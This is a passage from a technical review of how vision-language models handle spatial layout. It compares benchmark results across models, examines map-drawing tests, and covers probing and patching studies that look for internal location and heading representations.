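| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.0 | 45.7 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 63.3 | 83.7 | 66.0 | 82.3 |

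GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest with six pictures, at 63.3%, 18 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. A Four Mountains Test that included Sol might therefore show better results for current models than Frey's does.

The eight newer models scored 25.5 points higher on average with six pictures than with one. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models combine views. A simpler explanation may be that a model reads the sign for each axis from whichever picture shows that axis best and then combines the three signs, without forming a single layout.

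Zhang and colleagues found that models usually identified the objects and described their positions within a picture correctly, but often misjudged which way the axes pointed. The older models seem to have ignored the rods and assumed the usual directions. When the axes were turned by 180 degrees, which reverses those directions, Claude Sonnet 4 got every question wrong, a result that guessing is unlikely to produce. The newer models handled a half turn well and did worst at angles in between, perhaps partly because slanted axes make it harder to judge which side of the centre an object is on.

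When the second object always lay on one of the axes, which should be easier, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.3%, 11 points lower than when the object could be anywhere. Only two of the eight newer models did better with the restriction. The restriction may make the task harder because an object on one axis is exactly level with the centre on the other two. The model has to recognise both alignments, and a slight misjudgement of either makes the whole answer wrong.

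### Layouts from long videos

Six pictures taken around one object leave little to remember. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OVO-S-Bench*, tested 38 systems on videos of walks, drives and everyday activities, with 1,680 questions written by people. A question comes up at some point in a video, on average almost nine minutes in, and the model can use only what came before it. There are four levels:

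1. What is in view now, such as how far away something is.
2. What the video showed earlier, such as where an object was.
3. What would happen if something changed, such as whether a different route would work.
4. The layout of the whole place. Some questions ask for the direction from one room or landmark to another, some ask which areas connect, and some ask the model to match the route to a map.

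Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 59.2%, compared with 92.2% for people who could also look back through the video. Thirty-two of the 38 systems scored lowest on the fourth level, and Li and colleagues call allocentric mapping the main bottleneck. Larger models clearly did better on the first two levels, but size made little difference on the fourth, where InternVL3.5 scored 39.7% with 4 billion parameters and 40.5% with 241 billion.

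The people in this table watched each video once, without knowing the question in advance, while the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B, could look back over 128 frames.

| Level | People | Qwen3-VL-235B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current view | 93.2 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| 2. Earlier views | 81.0 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| 3. Imagined changes | 86.4 | 61.2 | 25.2 |
| 4. Whole layout | 79.2 | 45.7 | 33.5 |
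| 4a. Directions between places | 79.2 | 45.5 | 33.7 |
| 4b. How places connect | 86.7 | 70.8 | 15.9 |
| 4c. Matching the route to a map | 71.7 | 20.8 | 50.9 |

The fourth level is also the hardest for people, and the model is farthest behind them on the first level. Its low score on the fourth level comes largely from the map questions, on which it did no better than guessing. The percentages imply that only 53 of the level's 274 questions are map questions, but the score weights the three question types equally. If every question counted equally, the model would get 51.8% on the fourth level, about the same as on the first. The model usually knows which areas connect, but it can't fit the route it has seen onto a plan. Models showed the same weakness in GST-Bench when they had to place a camera on a floor plan.

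Li and colleagues found almost no relation between video length and accuracy among questions of the same level. When they gave five models only the frames from the parts of the video that contain the answer, overall accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points. The models therefore usually have the frames they need, and their errors come from how they use them.

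## Asking a model to draw its map

Different internal processes can lead to the same correct answer, so testers sometimes ask a model to write down where everything is, usually as a list of objects with coordinates. They can then compare this map with the true layout and with the model's own answers. If the map puts the fridge north of the door but the model answers that it is south, the model didn't read that answer off the map.

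To score a map, a tester first has to line it up with the true one, because a map with south at the top can be just as accurate as one with north at the top. Some scoring methods also accept a mirror-image map, even though it is inaccurate.

### A grid map from video

*Thinking in Space*, the December 2024 paper that introduced VSI-Bench, includes an early experiment of this kind. VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions on 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Some ask about layout, such as which object is closest to the TV or which way to turn on a route. Others ask for measurements, such as the area of a room, or for the order in which objects first appear. A measurement earns 10 points for each of ten error limits it meets, which range from 50% of the true value down to 5%. An estimate that is 22% off meets six of them and scores 60.

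People scored 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 percentage points above the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap was much narrower on measurement questions, which people also find hard.

To find out why the model failed, the researchers asked it to explain its answers and sorted 163 of its errors by hand. They classed about 71% as spatial reasoning errors, which included misjudged relations between objects and failures to convert between egocentric and allocentric layouts. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model said somebody walking from the door to the bed had to turn right to face the window, when the correct turn was left. The model explained its answers after giving them, so its explanations may not describe how it reached them.

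The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a list of object types and had it place each object on a 10 by 10 grid. They compared the distance between each pair of objects with the distance on the true map, and accepted errors of up to one square. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the score from placing the objects at random.

| True distance, in squares | Gemini 1.5 Pro, % correct | Random placement, % correct |
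|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.1 | 64 | 15 |
| 2.1–3.3 | 48 | 23 |
| 3.3–4.4 | 35 | 27 |
| 4.4–5.5 | 35 | 28 |
| 5.5–6.6 | 28 | 26 |
| 6.6–7.8 | 12 | 22 |
| 7.8–8.9 | 6 | 16 |
| 8.9–10.0 | 0 | 10 |

*Thinking in Space* concludes that the model forms a series of local maps rather than one global map. That may be right, but a single map drawn too small would produce the same pattern. If every distance on a map were 25% too short, pairs up to 4 squares apart would pass and the rest would fail. The last three rows fit this explanation, because scores below random placement suggest that the model consistently drew distant objects too close together. Squeezing the objects together would also earn credit for close pairs, even if the model didn't know which objects were neighbours. Rescaling each map to the correct size before scoring it would help to separate the two explanations, although a mirror-image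 map would still pass.

Drawing a map seemed to help with questions about which object is closest. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46% without a map, 56% after drawing its own and 66% when given the true one. These percentages fit a set of 50 questions, so the gain from its own map would be only about five questions. With a finer 20-by-20 grid, the true map raised the score to 78%, so rounding positions to a coarse grid had caused some of the errors. The smallest model tested, LLaVA-Video-7B, scored 40% without a map and 32% after drawing one.

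### Where VSI-Bench scores stand now

The best scores on VSI-Bench are now close to the human score. *SSR* (2026) reports 73.9 for a model trained to reconstruct room layouts, compared with 79.2 for people. The model did better than people at estimating sizes and distances. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 for a model with only 4 billion parameters, and *SpatialMind* (November 2026) 72.3 for one with 10 billion.

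General-purpose models have lower published scores. Gemini 3 Pro got 52.5 in *ChainSpace* (2026) and 60.5 in *ReVSI*, which leaves out the questions about order of appearance. Newer models are probably better. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports video understanding scores of 74.3 for GPT-6 Astra, 75.6 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 82.6 for people, but these scores combine VSI-Bench with another test.

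The specialised models' lead shrinks on better questions. *ReVSI* corrects wrong reference answers caused by faulty room scans and limits its questions to objects visible in the frames a model receives. The table gives average scores on the seven tasks that the two benchmarks share.

| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 |
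| VST-7B, trained on spatial questions | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Cambrian-S-7B, trained on spatial questions | 67.5 | 49.1 |

VST-7B started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 32.6 on both benchmarks. Spatial training raised its score by about 33 points on VSI-Bench and 14 on ReVSI, so more than half of the VSI-Bench gain did not carry over. Some gains persist under stricter testing. In *SpatialDuet* (2026), a system that led another specialised model by 6.9 points on VSI-Bench kept a similar lead on Brown and colleagues' version, which omits the predictable questions.

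### Maps with and without viewpoints

What someone sees depends on their own position and direction as well as on where the objects are. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares two kinds of written map, one that gives only the objects' positions and one that also gives the position and direction of each camera view.

Their benchmark, MindCube, has 21,154 questions on 976 small groups of pictures. The camera turns on the spot, moves around the objects, or shows a central object with a different neighbour behind it each time. Most questions are about something not visible in the current view. The best of the 17 models they tested scored 47.6%, compared with about 32% for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro has since scored 63.9% in *Spatial-TTT* (2026), where people scored 94.5%, and Cai reports 85.7% after spatial training.

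The map experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 1,050 of the questions. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning on answers in the same format. The last column gives the share of the fine-tuned model's maps in which every relation between two objects was correct.

| What the model wrote | Accuracy before training, % | Accuracy after training, % | Fully correct maps after training, % |
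|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.8 | 52.7 | – |
| Reasoning, then answer | 40.5 | 55.4 | – |
| Object map, then answer | – | 54.3 | 45.5 |
| Object and viewpoint map, then answer | – | 52.5 | 13.9 |
| Object map, reasoning, then answer | 41.3 | 57.8 | 35.3 |
| Object and viewpoint map, reasoning, then answer | 40.6 | 54.3 | 15.3 |

Before training, the maps made no clear difference. The three scores ranged from 40.5 to 41.3%, a gap smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. The untrained model drew a fully correct object map only 7% of the time, and it couldn't use a correct map either. When it received the true map with viewpoints instead of the pictures, it scored 32.0% if it answered at once and 41.4% if it reasoned first.

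After training, the best method was to draw an object map and then reason from it. This scored 5.1 points higher than training on answers alone and 2.4 points higher than reasoning without a map. Wang and colleagues give the total gain as 20 points, but about 15 of those came from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding viewpoints to the maps made them less accurate and didn't improve the answers, although the questions depend on viewpoints. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 61.3% with object maps and 59.1% without a map.

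A model can learn to draw a layout without learning to use it, and the models that drew the best maps did not give the best answers. In one version of the training, every map listed its objects in the same spatial order, which made the maps easier to learn. A model that drew an object map before answering got 89% of its maps fully correct, but it answered only 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.3% for a model trained without maps.

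### Mapping while exploring

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues have the model collect its own information. It starts at a random spot in three connected rooms with twelve objects. It can go to an object it sees, rotate in quarter turns, or look at the 90 degrees in front of it. It has up to 20 steps and decides when to stop. It then answers questions such as the direction from one object to another, or what it would see from a given spot.

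Each layout comes in a text version, where the model reads descriptions such as "front-left and near" for a chair, and a picture version, where it sees the scene. As a control, models also answered from the log of a scripted explorer, without choosing any moves. The table shows average scores.

| | Text, scripted log | Text, own exploration | Pictures, scripted log | Pictures, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
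| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
| People | – | 86.7 | – | 96.4 |

The choice between text and pictures matters more than active exploration, which Zhang and colleagues call the bottleneck. The three models lost between 24 and 36 points when they explored with pictures instead of text, and between 3 and 18 points when they explored for themselves instead of using a log. People did better with pictures, but only three people took part, with five scenes of each kind.

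GPT-5.2's exploration explains some of its loss. It tended to go through each new door immediately, before it had seen the whole room, whereas Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around a room before leaving. The scripted explorer for the text version was also very thorough. When GPT-5.2 was given the log of a simpler explorer that took about nine steps, it scored 83.9, which reduces its loss from 18 points to 12.

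Exploring can help a model. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 54.8% on questions about spatial relations when it chose its own views, 50.4% when it received one fixed view and 38.9% when it received several. The effect of exploring probably depends on how informative the supplied views are.

#### The map at each step

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write a map at each step, giving every object's position and facing direction. The model's starting position and heading set the axes, so a mirror-image map would be wrong.

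In the text version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got 91 to 93% of the objects' facing directions right in their final maps. In the picture version, they got 20% and 32% right, respectively, where random guessing among the four possible directions would give 25%. Their position scores were 75 and 76 with text, and 42 and 63 with pictures. The position score falls exponentially as the typical error grows relative to the objects' typical distance from the starting point. For a map that includes every object, a score of 75 means an error of roughly 29% of that distance, and a score of 42 means roughly 87%.

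Both models tracked their own heading very well, even with pictures (93% and 99%). This is consistent with their trouble with headings in video, because here the model chose each turn instead of having to work it out from the frames.

The maps also got worse over time, so the final ones were less accurate than the models' first placements of the objects. A model would sometimes place an object correctly when it first saw it, then move it to a wrong place several steps later. With pictures, a model's record of an object it had already seen was at least as accurate as one step earlier in only 56 to 65% of checks.

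#### When things move

After the first exploration, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four objects and sent the model back to find what had changed. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 98 to 99 out of 100 at identifying the changes. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 68 for moved objects and 14 for turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83 and 24. GPT-5.2 also took an average of about six more steps after seeing the last changed object.

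In the picture version, GPT-5.2 left the old facing direction on its map for 69% of the turned objects, and Gemini 3 Pro for 51%. With text, they did so for 6% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia, meaning that a model keeps its old belief despite new evidence. But the models could barely tell which way objects faced, so they may have had no usable new evidence. The low rates with text suggest that they update readily when they can read the new direction. GPT-5.2's position errors are better evidence of inertia, because they tended towards the old locations even though the model perceived positions fairly well.

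### Floor plans from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* has each AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) draw floor plans of 50 apartments, one after another, from about 20 photographs of each. A plan shows the rooms, their relative sizes and the doors between them. The agent can keep notes from one apartment to the next.

On this benchmark, a random plan scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. The benchmark came out in May 2026, and GPT-5.5, the best model available then, scores 0.362. By October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as people, though the tie is approximate because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497.

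Half of the score is the overlap between the connections on the drawn plan and those on the true one, calculated as the number of connections on both plans divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a hall connects to a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, and the kitchen connects to a living room. If an agent connects the living room to the hall instead, three connections are on both plans and five are on at least one, so the overlap is 0.6. Another 45% of the score comes from the number of doors per room, how densely the rooms connect, and the numbers of rooms and doors, and the remaining 5% comes from orientation.

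A plan also gets full credit if it is rotated or mirrored, so an agent can match people's scores without knowing whether the kitchen is to the left or right of the hall. It would need to know that to recognise the apartment from another side. Gemini 4 Carbon's score is therefore compatible with the failures on rotated landscapes in Frey's 4MT-VLM, although Frey tested older models. Qwen3-VL-235B showed the same contrast in OVO-S-Bench, where it was much better at connections than at maps.

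Agents may also earn some of their score by guessing from common patterns, such as bathrooms opening off halls, without working out the layout. The notes let an agent record these patterns as it goes. A score of zero corresponds to a random plan, so the scoring doesn't correct for this. Andon Labs could measure the effect by having agents draw plans from a list of rooms, without photographs.

### Whether the model uses the map it draws

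A model asked for a map can look back through the video or pictures, estimate where each object is, and write down coordinates. It may do none of this when it answers an ordinary question. An accurate map shows that the model can work out the layout when asked, but not that it had already represented the layout or that it uses a layout to answer ordinary questions.

Other results suggest that a model's answers can be inconsistent with its map. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) compared 13 VLMs' descriptions of a scene's structure with their answers to questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the structure as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did but scored 11 points lower on the questions. For commercial models, answers derived from their own descriptions were often more accurate than the answers they gave directly, so the models had information they weren't using. The researchers had turned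 off extended reasoning for most of these models, which might use this information better with it on.

In *Theory of Space*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 95% when given the true map, so strong models can answer from an accurate map, unlike the small model in MindCube. But their scores fell slightly when they wrote out their own map before answering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' internal picture of the scene is richer than the map they write. Alternatively, the models may answer many questions by going back to the relevant observations, without any overall map. In that case, a written map with mistakes would only mislead them.

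Zhang and colleagues still consider the maps useful for diagnosis, because models with better maps gave better answers. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.47 with text and 0.57 and 0.65 with pictures, so map quality accounts for about 17 to 42% of the variation in answer scores. Some scenes are harder to see or explore, which would lower both map quality and answer scores even if the model never used the map.

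A tester can check whether a model uses the map it has drawn by swapping two objects on the map, then asking a question whose answer depends on the swap. If the model's answer matches the altered map, the model is reading from the map. If the answer is the same as before the swap, the model is relying on something else, such as the original pictures. The test requires a written map, so it can't show what the model does when nobody asks for one.

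## Looking for spatial representations inside the network

Researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the answer, to find out how it stores a scene when nobody asks it for a map.

A language model splits its input into tokens. In a VLM, a vision encoder also turns the picture into image tokens, each covering a small patch. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers, often about 30. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens. For example, one head might copy information from the patch that shows a cup to the word "cup" in the question.

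### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information out of a model's activations. A researcher could use one to test whether the model tracks which way Ana is facing.

1. The researcher gives the model many texts in which Ana turns, and notes her correct final heading for each.
2. For each text, the researcher records the activation of one token at one layer.
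3. A classifier learns to predict the heading from those numbers. It is usually linear, so it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The researcher tests the classifier on new texts. With four possible headings, guessing would give 25%.

Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the information appears.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, when a model answers a question about where the cup is, a probe might also read the colour of the kitchen wall from the same token, although the colour is irrelevant to the answer. The information may also be there only because the input stated it. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the model may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

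To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the answer. There are three common ways to do this:

- Ablation switches off part of the network, such as one attention head.
- Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. If the cup is on the left, and copying in activations from a picture with the cup on the right makes the model answer "right", those activations carry the cup's side.
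- Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to an activation, such as the average difference between "cup on the right" and "cup on the left".

Any of these interventions can change an answer simply by damaging the model, so a good study includes a control, such as making a random change of the same size or ablating randomly chosen heads.

### Tracking a heading in text

Yang and colleagues used VRUBench, their text test of an observer turning on the spot, to look for the observer's heading inside several models. They trained probes on the token at the end of each turn, at every layer. In most layers, the probes recovered the direction and angle of the turn with over 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the text states both.

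The model has to work out the observer's heading after each turn, relative to the starting direction, because the text doesn't state it. Probes read the heading much less accurately at every layer, and less accurately in language models than in VLMs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy for the heading rose until about layer 20 of 28, then fell.

Some of this accuracy may not require any tracking. After the first turn, the angle alone gives the heading if it is 0, 180 or 360 degrees, and leaves two possibilities if it is 90 or 270. A probe that read only the angle would be right about 80% of the time if all five angles were equally common. After later turns, it would also need the previous heading.

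#### Path patching

Yang and colleagues then used path patching, which tests one route through the network at a time. In the earlier example, the observer sees a lamp, a plant and a clock, and a final left turn brings the lamp back into view.

1. Make a second version of the text in which the final turn goes right, so that the correct answer is "unknown".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the output of every attention head.
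3. Run the original version again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second version. Hold the other heads at their original outputs.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "lamp" to "unknown", where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

They changed only the last turn because reversing an earlier one could contradict what the observer sees next.

Only a few attention heads had a noticeable effect, and most of these were in layers 21 to 28, where the heading becomes harder to read. Accuracy dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues disabled the most influential heads, but stayed stable when they disabled random ones.

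In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of these heads attends to all the candidate answers, and two others focus on the answer that the model goes on to give. A fourth attends strongly to the word "unknown". Disabling this fourth head cut the share of "unknown" answers from 65.8% to 40.7%. "Unknown" is probably correct for only about 35% of the questions, so the head seems to push the model towards an answer it already gives too often.

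Yang and colleagues conclude that the model works out the heading but fails to connect it with the object seen in that direction. They infer this from the model's low score rather than measuring it directly. Since the probes read the heading imperfectly, the model may often have the wrong heading. A more direct test would check whether the model still answers wrongly on the questions where a probe reads the correct heading.

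They also retrained only the 32 most influential heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hold less than 1% of its parameters, and compared this with retraining the whole model. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU and BBH are tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| | VRUBench | SpinBench (pictures) | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 48.7 | 44.8 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| 32 heads retrained | 78.7 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 48.4 |
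| Whole model retrained | 96.3 | 47.3 | 55.6 | 35.8 |

Retraining the heads gave most of the improvement without the loss of general ability. This doesn't prove that these heads caused the original errors, because retraining other heads might have helped too.

The heading in VRUBench is world-centred because it is measured from the starting direction, which stays fixed while the observer turns. These results are some evidence that models can represent a direction independently of the current view, but they can't show that models build a map, because the task doesn't involve positions.

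### Locations attached to words

With pictures, the clearest findings concern where an object appears in the image. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied 11 VLMs. They placed pictures of objects at each position of a 4 by 4 grid, asked questions such as "Is there a dog?" and recorded the model's activation at the word naming the object. To remove what is specific to dogs, they subtracted the dog's average activation over all 16 positions. They then averaged what remained over many objects for each position, and they call the resulting list of numbers a spatial ID. When plotted, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid.

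To test whether the models use these IDs, they added the ID for the opposite position to the object's word while the model processed an ordinary photograph. This reversed a median of about 64% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random numbers of the same size. Even random changes of this size disrupted the models, so only about 35 percentage points of the effect can be attributed to location.

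The grid is two-dimensional and follows positions in the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, steering with IDs that differed only in height also changed the answers about which object was in front. Kang and colleagues pair "above" with "behind" in one place and with "front" in another. Either way, the model seems to have no separate direction for depth. A model that treats higher as farther, as many did in the tests by Min and colleagues, would also mix height with depth.

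The IDs also help show where errors arise. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B gave wrong answers, the IDs on the object words tended to be wrong too, so the error probably arose before the models compared the two objects.

### Where the locations come from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced this information back through five VLMs with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on a given side of another.

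Cui and colleagues trained probes on the image tokens as they leave the vision encoder. The probes identified which of the three positions a square occupied almost perfectly. On the empty background, they labelled whole strips of the picture according to the nearest square. In a patching experiment, exchanging only the tokens of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer. When the strips around the squares were exchanged as well, Qwen2-VL-7B switched to the other square's colour.

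They then removed the positions from the image tokens but kept the colours. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and patching showed that the language model's middle layers were building their own record of the order. The vision encoder is therefore the main source of location information, and the language model is a weaker one.

The language model also has to recover the layout of the picture, because it receives the image tokens as one long sequence. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, found that it can infer the rows from traces of position left in the tokens and from distinctive tokens at the corners. They also asked models to draw a box around an object. Replacing the object's tokens with an average token cut InternVL3.5-8B's score from 72.6% to 11.3%, while replacing a similar share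 of random tokens barely affected it. Copying some of the object's tokens into the surrounding area made the box grow to match.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether strengthening the location signal would correct errors on ordinary photographs. They added the directions found by their probes to all the image tokens. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. They set the strength separately for each question, which inflates these figures, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength using other questions.

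It is less clear why this works. Making the same addition to every token can't give the model the location of a particular object. It may instead make the model rely more on position in general. That would explain why a probe trained on left and right corrected errors about above and below almost as well (33%) as one trained on above and below (35%).

### Which object is the reference

Knowing where two objects are isn't enough to tell whether the answer is "left" or "right", because the answer reverses when the question swaps them. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, looked for both pieces of information in three VLMs and in the text-only models those VLMs are built on. They gave the VLMs each scene as a picture or a description, and gave the text-only models only the description.

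Patching suggests that the information moves in stages. In early layers, an object's location is in the tokens of the picture or description. In middle layers, it is in the words that name the objects in the question, and in late layers, the answer is in the final token. Song and colleagues then steered the activations at the object words as if the two objects had swapped places. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched at the layer where steering worked best.

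| Model | VLM, picture | VLM, description | Text-only model, description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 75.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 93.8 | 87.0 | 65.1 |
| Pixtral (12B) | 87.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |

Random and unrelated directions had much weaker effects. The text-only models had therefore learned to attach locations to words without training on pictures, although steering worked less well on these models.

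To find how models represent the reference object, Song and colleagues compared a word's activation when its object was the target with its activation when the object was the reference. In "Is the square to the left or right of the triangle?", the square is the target, the object to be located. Swapping the two shapes makes the square the reference. The average difference between the two activations pointed in much the same direction for different objects. Reversing this difference made the models less likely to choose the correct answer.

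Strengthening this difference on photographs made the models more consistent when the two objects in a question were swapped. The text-only model behind Pixtral improved most, answering both versions correctly 58.8% of the time, up from 50.0%. With pictures, the gains were 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

This direction doesn't encode a frame of reference in the sense that matters for perspective taking. Levinson warned that changing the reference object is different from changing the axes. Both questions above use the picture's left and right, and Song and colleagues tested this direction only on questions about left, right, above and below.

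### Heads that respond to spatial questions

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that specialise in spatial reasoning. They had a model break 1,142 questions into 3,759 smaller ones and label each with the abilities it needs, such as spatial perception, relational reasoning or arithmetic. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the outputs of all the heads, and ranked the heads by their contribution. Fewer than 9% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B mattered noticeably for any of the eight abilities, and under 1% mattered for spatial perception.

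Ablating the spatial heads lowered accuracy on spatial-perception questions in all six models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 53.4%, compared with 75.9% when Ma and colleagues ablated the same number of random heads. However, several of the random-ablation scores match, to two decimal places, the scores reported elsewhere for the unmodified models. Either the random ablation had no effect or the reported numbers are wrong, so this control is doubtful.

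Another result suggests that the heads are involved in more than spatial reasoning. Ablating them cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about photographs, from 62.5% to 21.8%. A model that had lost only its spatial ability should still score about 50% by guessing, so the ablated model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Strengthening the heads raised the score by 1.3 points on 200 questions, which is well within chance variation.

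The study also can't show which frame the heads use, because the probe predicts the type of question the model is answering. Questions about the camera's left and about Ben's left can have the same label.

### Maps in networks trained to navigate

All the location codes found so far in networks that process pictures are in image coordinates. A world-centred code would have to stay the same while the camera moves.

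Neural networks can develop spatial representations when they learn to navigate. In 2018, a DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino trained a network to track its position from its own speed and turns. Some of its units became active at places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor, as neurons called grid cells do in the brain's entorhinal cortex. An agent that used these units could take shortcuts.

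In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but few developed grid-like units, and those few did so only with particular choices about how to encode the training signal. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that theory had already predicted which choices would produce grids. Both sides accept that networks can track position without grid-like units, so the absence of such units in a VLM would not prove that it has no map.

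In 2023, a team led by Erik Wijmans trained agents without vision to reach given points in simulated houses. The agents could sense only their own movement, yet they succeeded about 95% of the time. The researchers could decode a rough floor plan from the agents' memory, and a second agent that received this memory took shorter routes. Those shorter routes are better evidence than a probe alone that the agents use a map. But these agents trained for a long time on a task that rewards remembering a layout, and they received their own movements as numbers, whereas a VLM has to infer the camera's movement from the frames.

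### Looking for a world-centred code in VLMs

In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) tested directly for an allocentric code. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B videos of coloured shapes on a floor, filmed by a moving camera. They averaged each object's image tokens over the whole video and trained probes to predict the object's position from this average, in coordinates fixed to the scene.

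The probes mostly failed to recover position. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they identified an object's shape perfectly and its colour 51% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. For position, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was −0.09 for the x coordinate and 0.28 for the z coordinate. Wang and Gao suggest that the z result reflects depth cues. But they describe z as the object's height above the floor, which depends on its size, so the probe may only have detected size.

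They argue that a map is present but that information about colour and shape obscures it. They therefore averaged each object's activations over many scenes in which it stood in different places. This average keeps only what identifies the object, and they removed it from the activations. In what remained, objects close together in the scene tended to have similar activations, most clearly in the middle layers.

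Image coordinates averaged over the frames of a video could produce this pattern without a world-centred code, because objects that are close together in a room also appear close together in most frames. The measure also uses only distances between objects, so a mirror image of the room would score the same.

Wang and Gao also tried to show that the models rely on colour instead of position. Swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which of two objects was closer to a third, and swapping their positions changed 48.6%. They expected that swapping colours would not affect a model that relied on position. However, the questions identify objects by colour and shape, as in "the magenta cube". Swapping the colours changes which object fits that description, or leaves none that does, so even a model with a perfect map might change its answer.

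Wang and Gao's steering test doesn't establish their abstract's claim that the filtered code "causally controls the model's spatial outputs". They added a direction taken from a probe's weights to an object's activations, and the probe's estimate of the object's position moved the right way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control direction. Adding that direction should move the probe's estimate by design, and they didn't measure the model's answers. A stronger test would train a probe on videos filmed from one side of a room, test it on videos filmed from another, and then check whether steering changes the model's answers about the layout.

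Their training experiment does measure answers. While fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the simple scenes, they added a penalty whenever the model gave nearby objects very different activations. The model then scored 35.6% on VSI-Bench and 48.3% on MindCube, compared with 29.3% and 41.3% after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. The largest gain on VSI-Bench, 12.1 points, was on the left-or-right questions. Arranging activations by distance therefore seems to help a model answer spatial questions, but this is evidence about what the model can learn, not that it had a map before training.

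## Choosing a remedy and reading what it shows

Wang and Gao improved a model's answers by changing how it stores positions. Most remedies instead supply something the model may lack, such as a procedure, a set of coordinates or practice questions, so trying one also tests what was missing. The result is easiest to interpret when a remedy supplies only one thing, as when Cao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Pro the camera data for each picture, though supplying several things at once may work better.

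### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to describe the layout before it answers. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (March 2026) tests a prompt called TRACE. The model first sets up axes, with the camera's starting point as the origin and the room's most obvious straight line as north. It then lists the camera's positions and directions over time, and every object with its estimated coordinates, appearance and neighbours. Finally, it answers the question in the same response.

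On VSI-Bench, TRACE raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 52.6 to 60.2. But asking the model for a simple grid map instead raised it to 59.7, and telling it to split the question into smaller ones, without mentioning a map, raised it to 59.5. So most of the gain probably came from working in stages rather than from the allocentric description.

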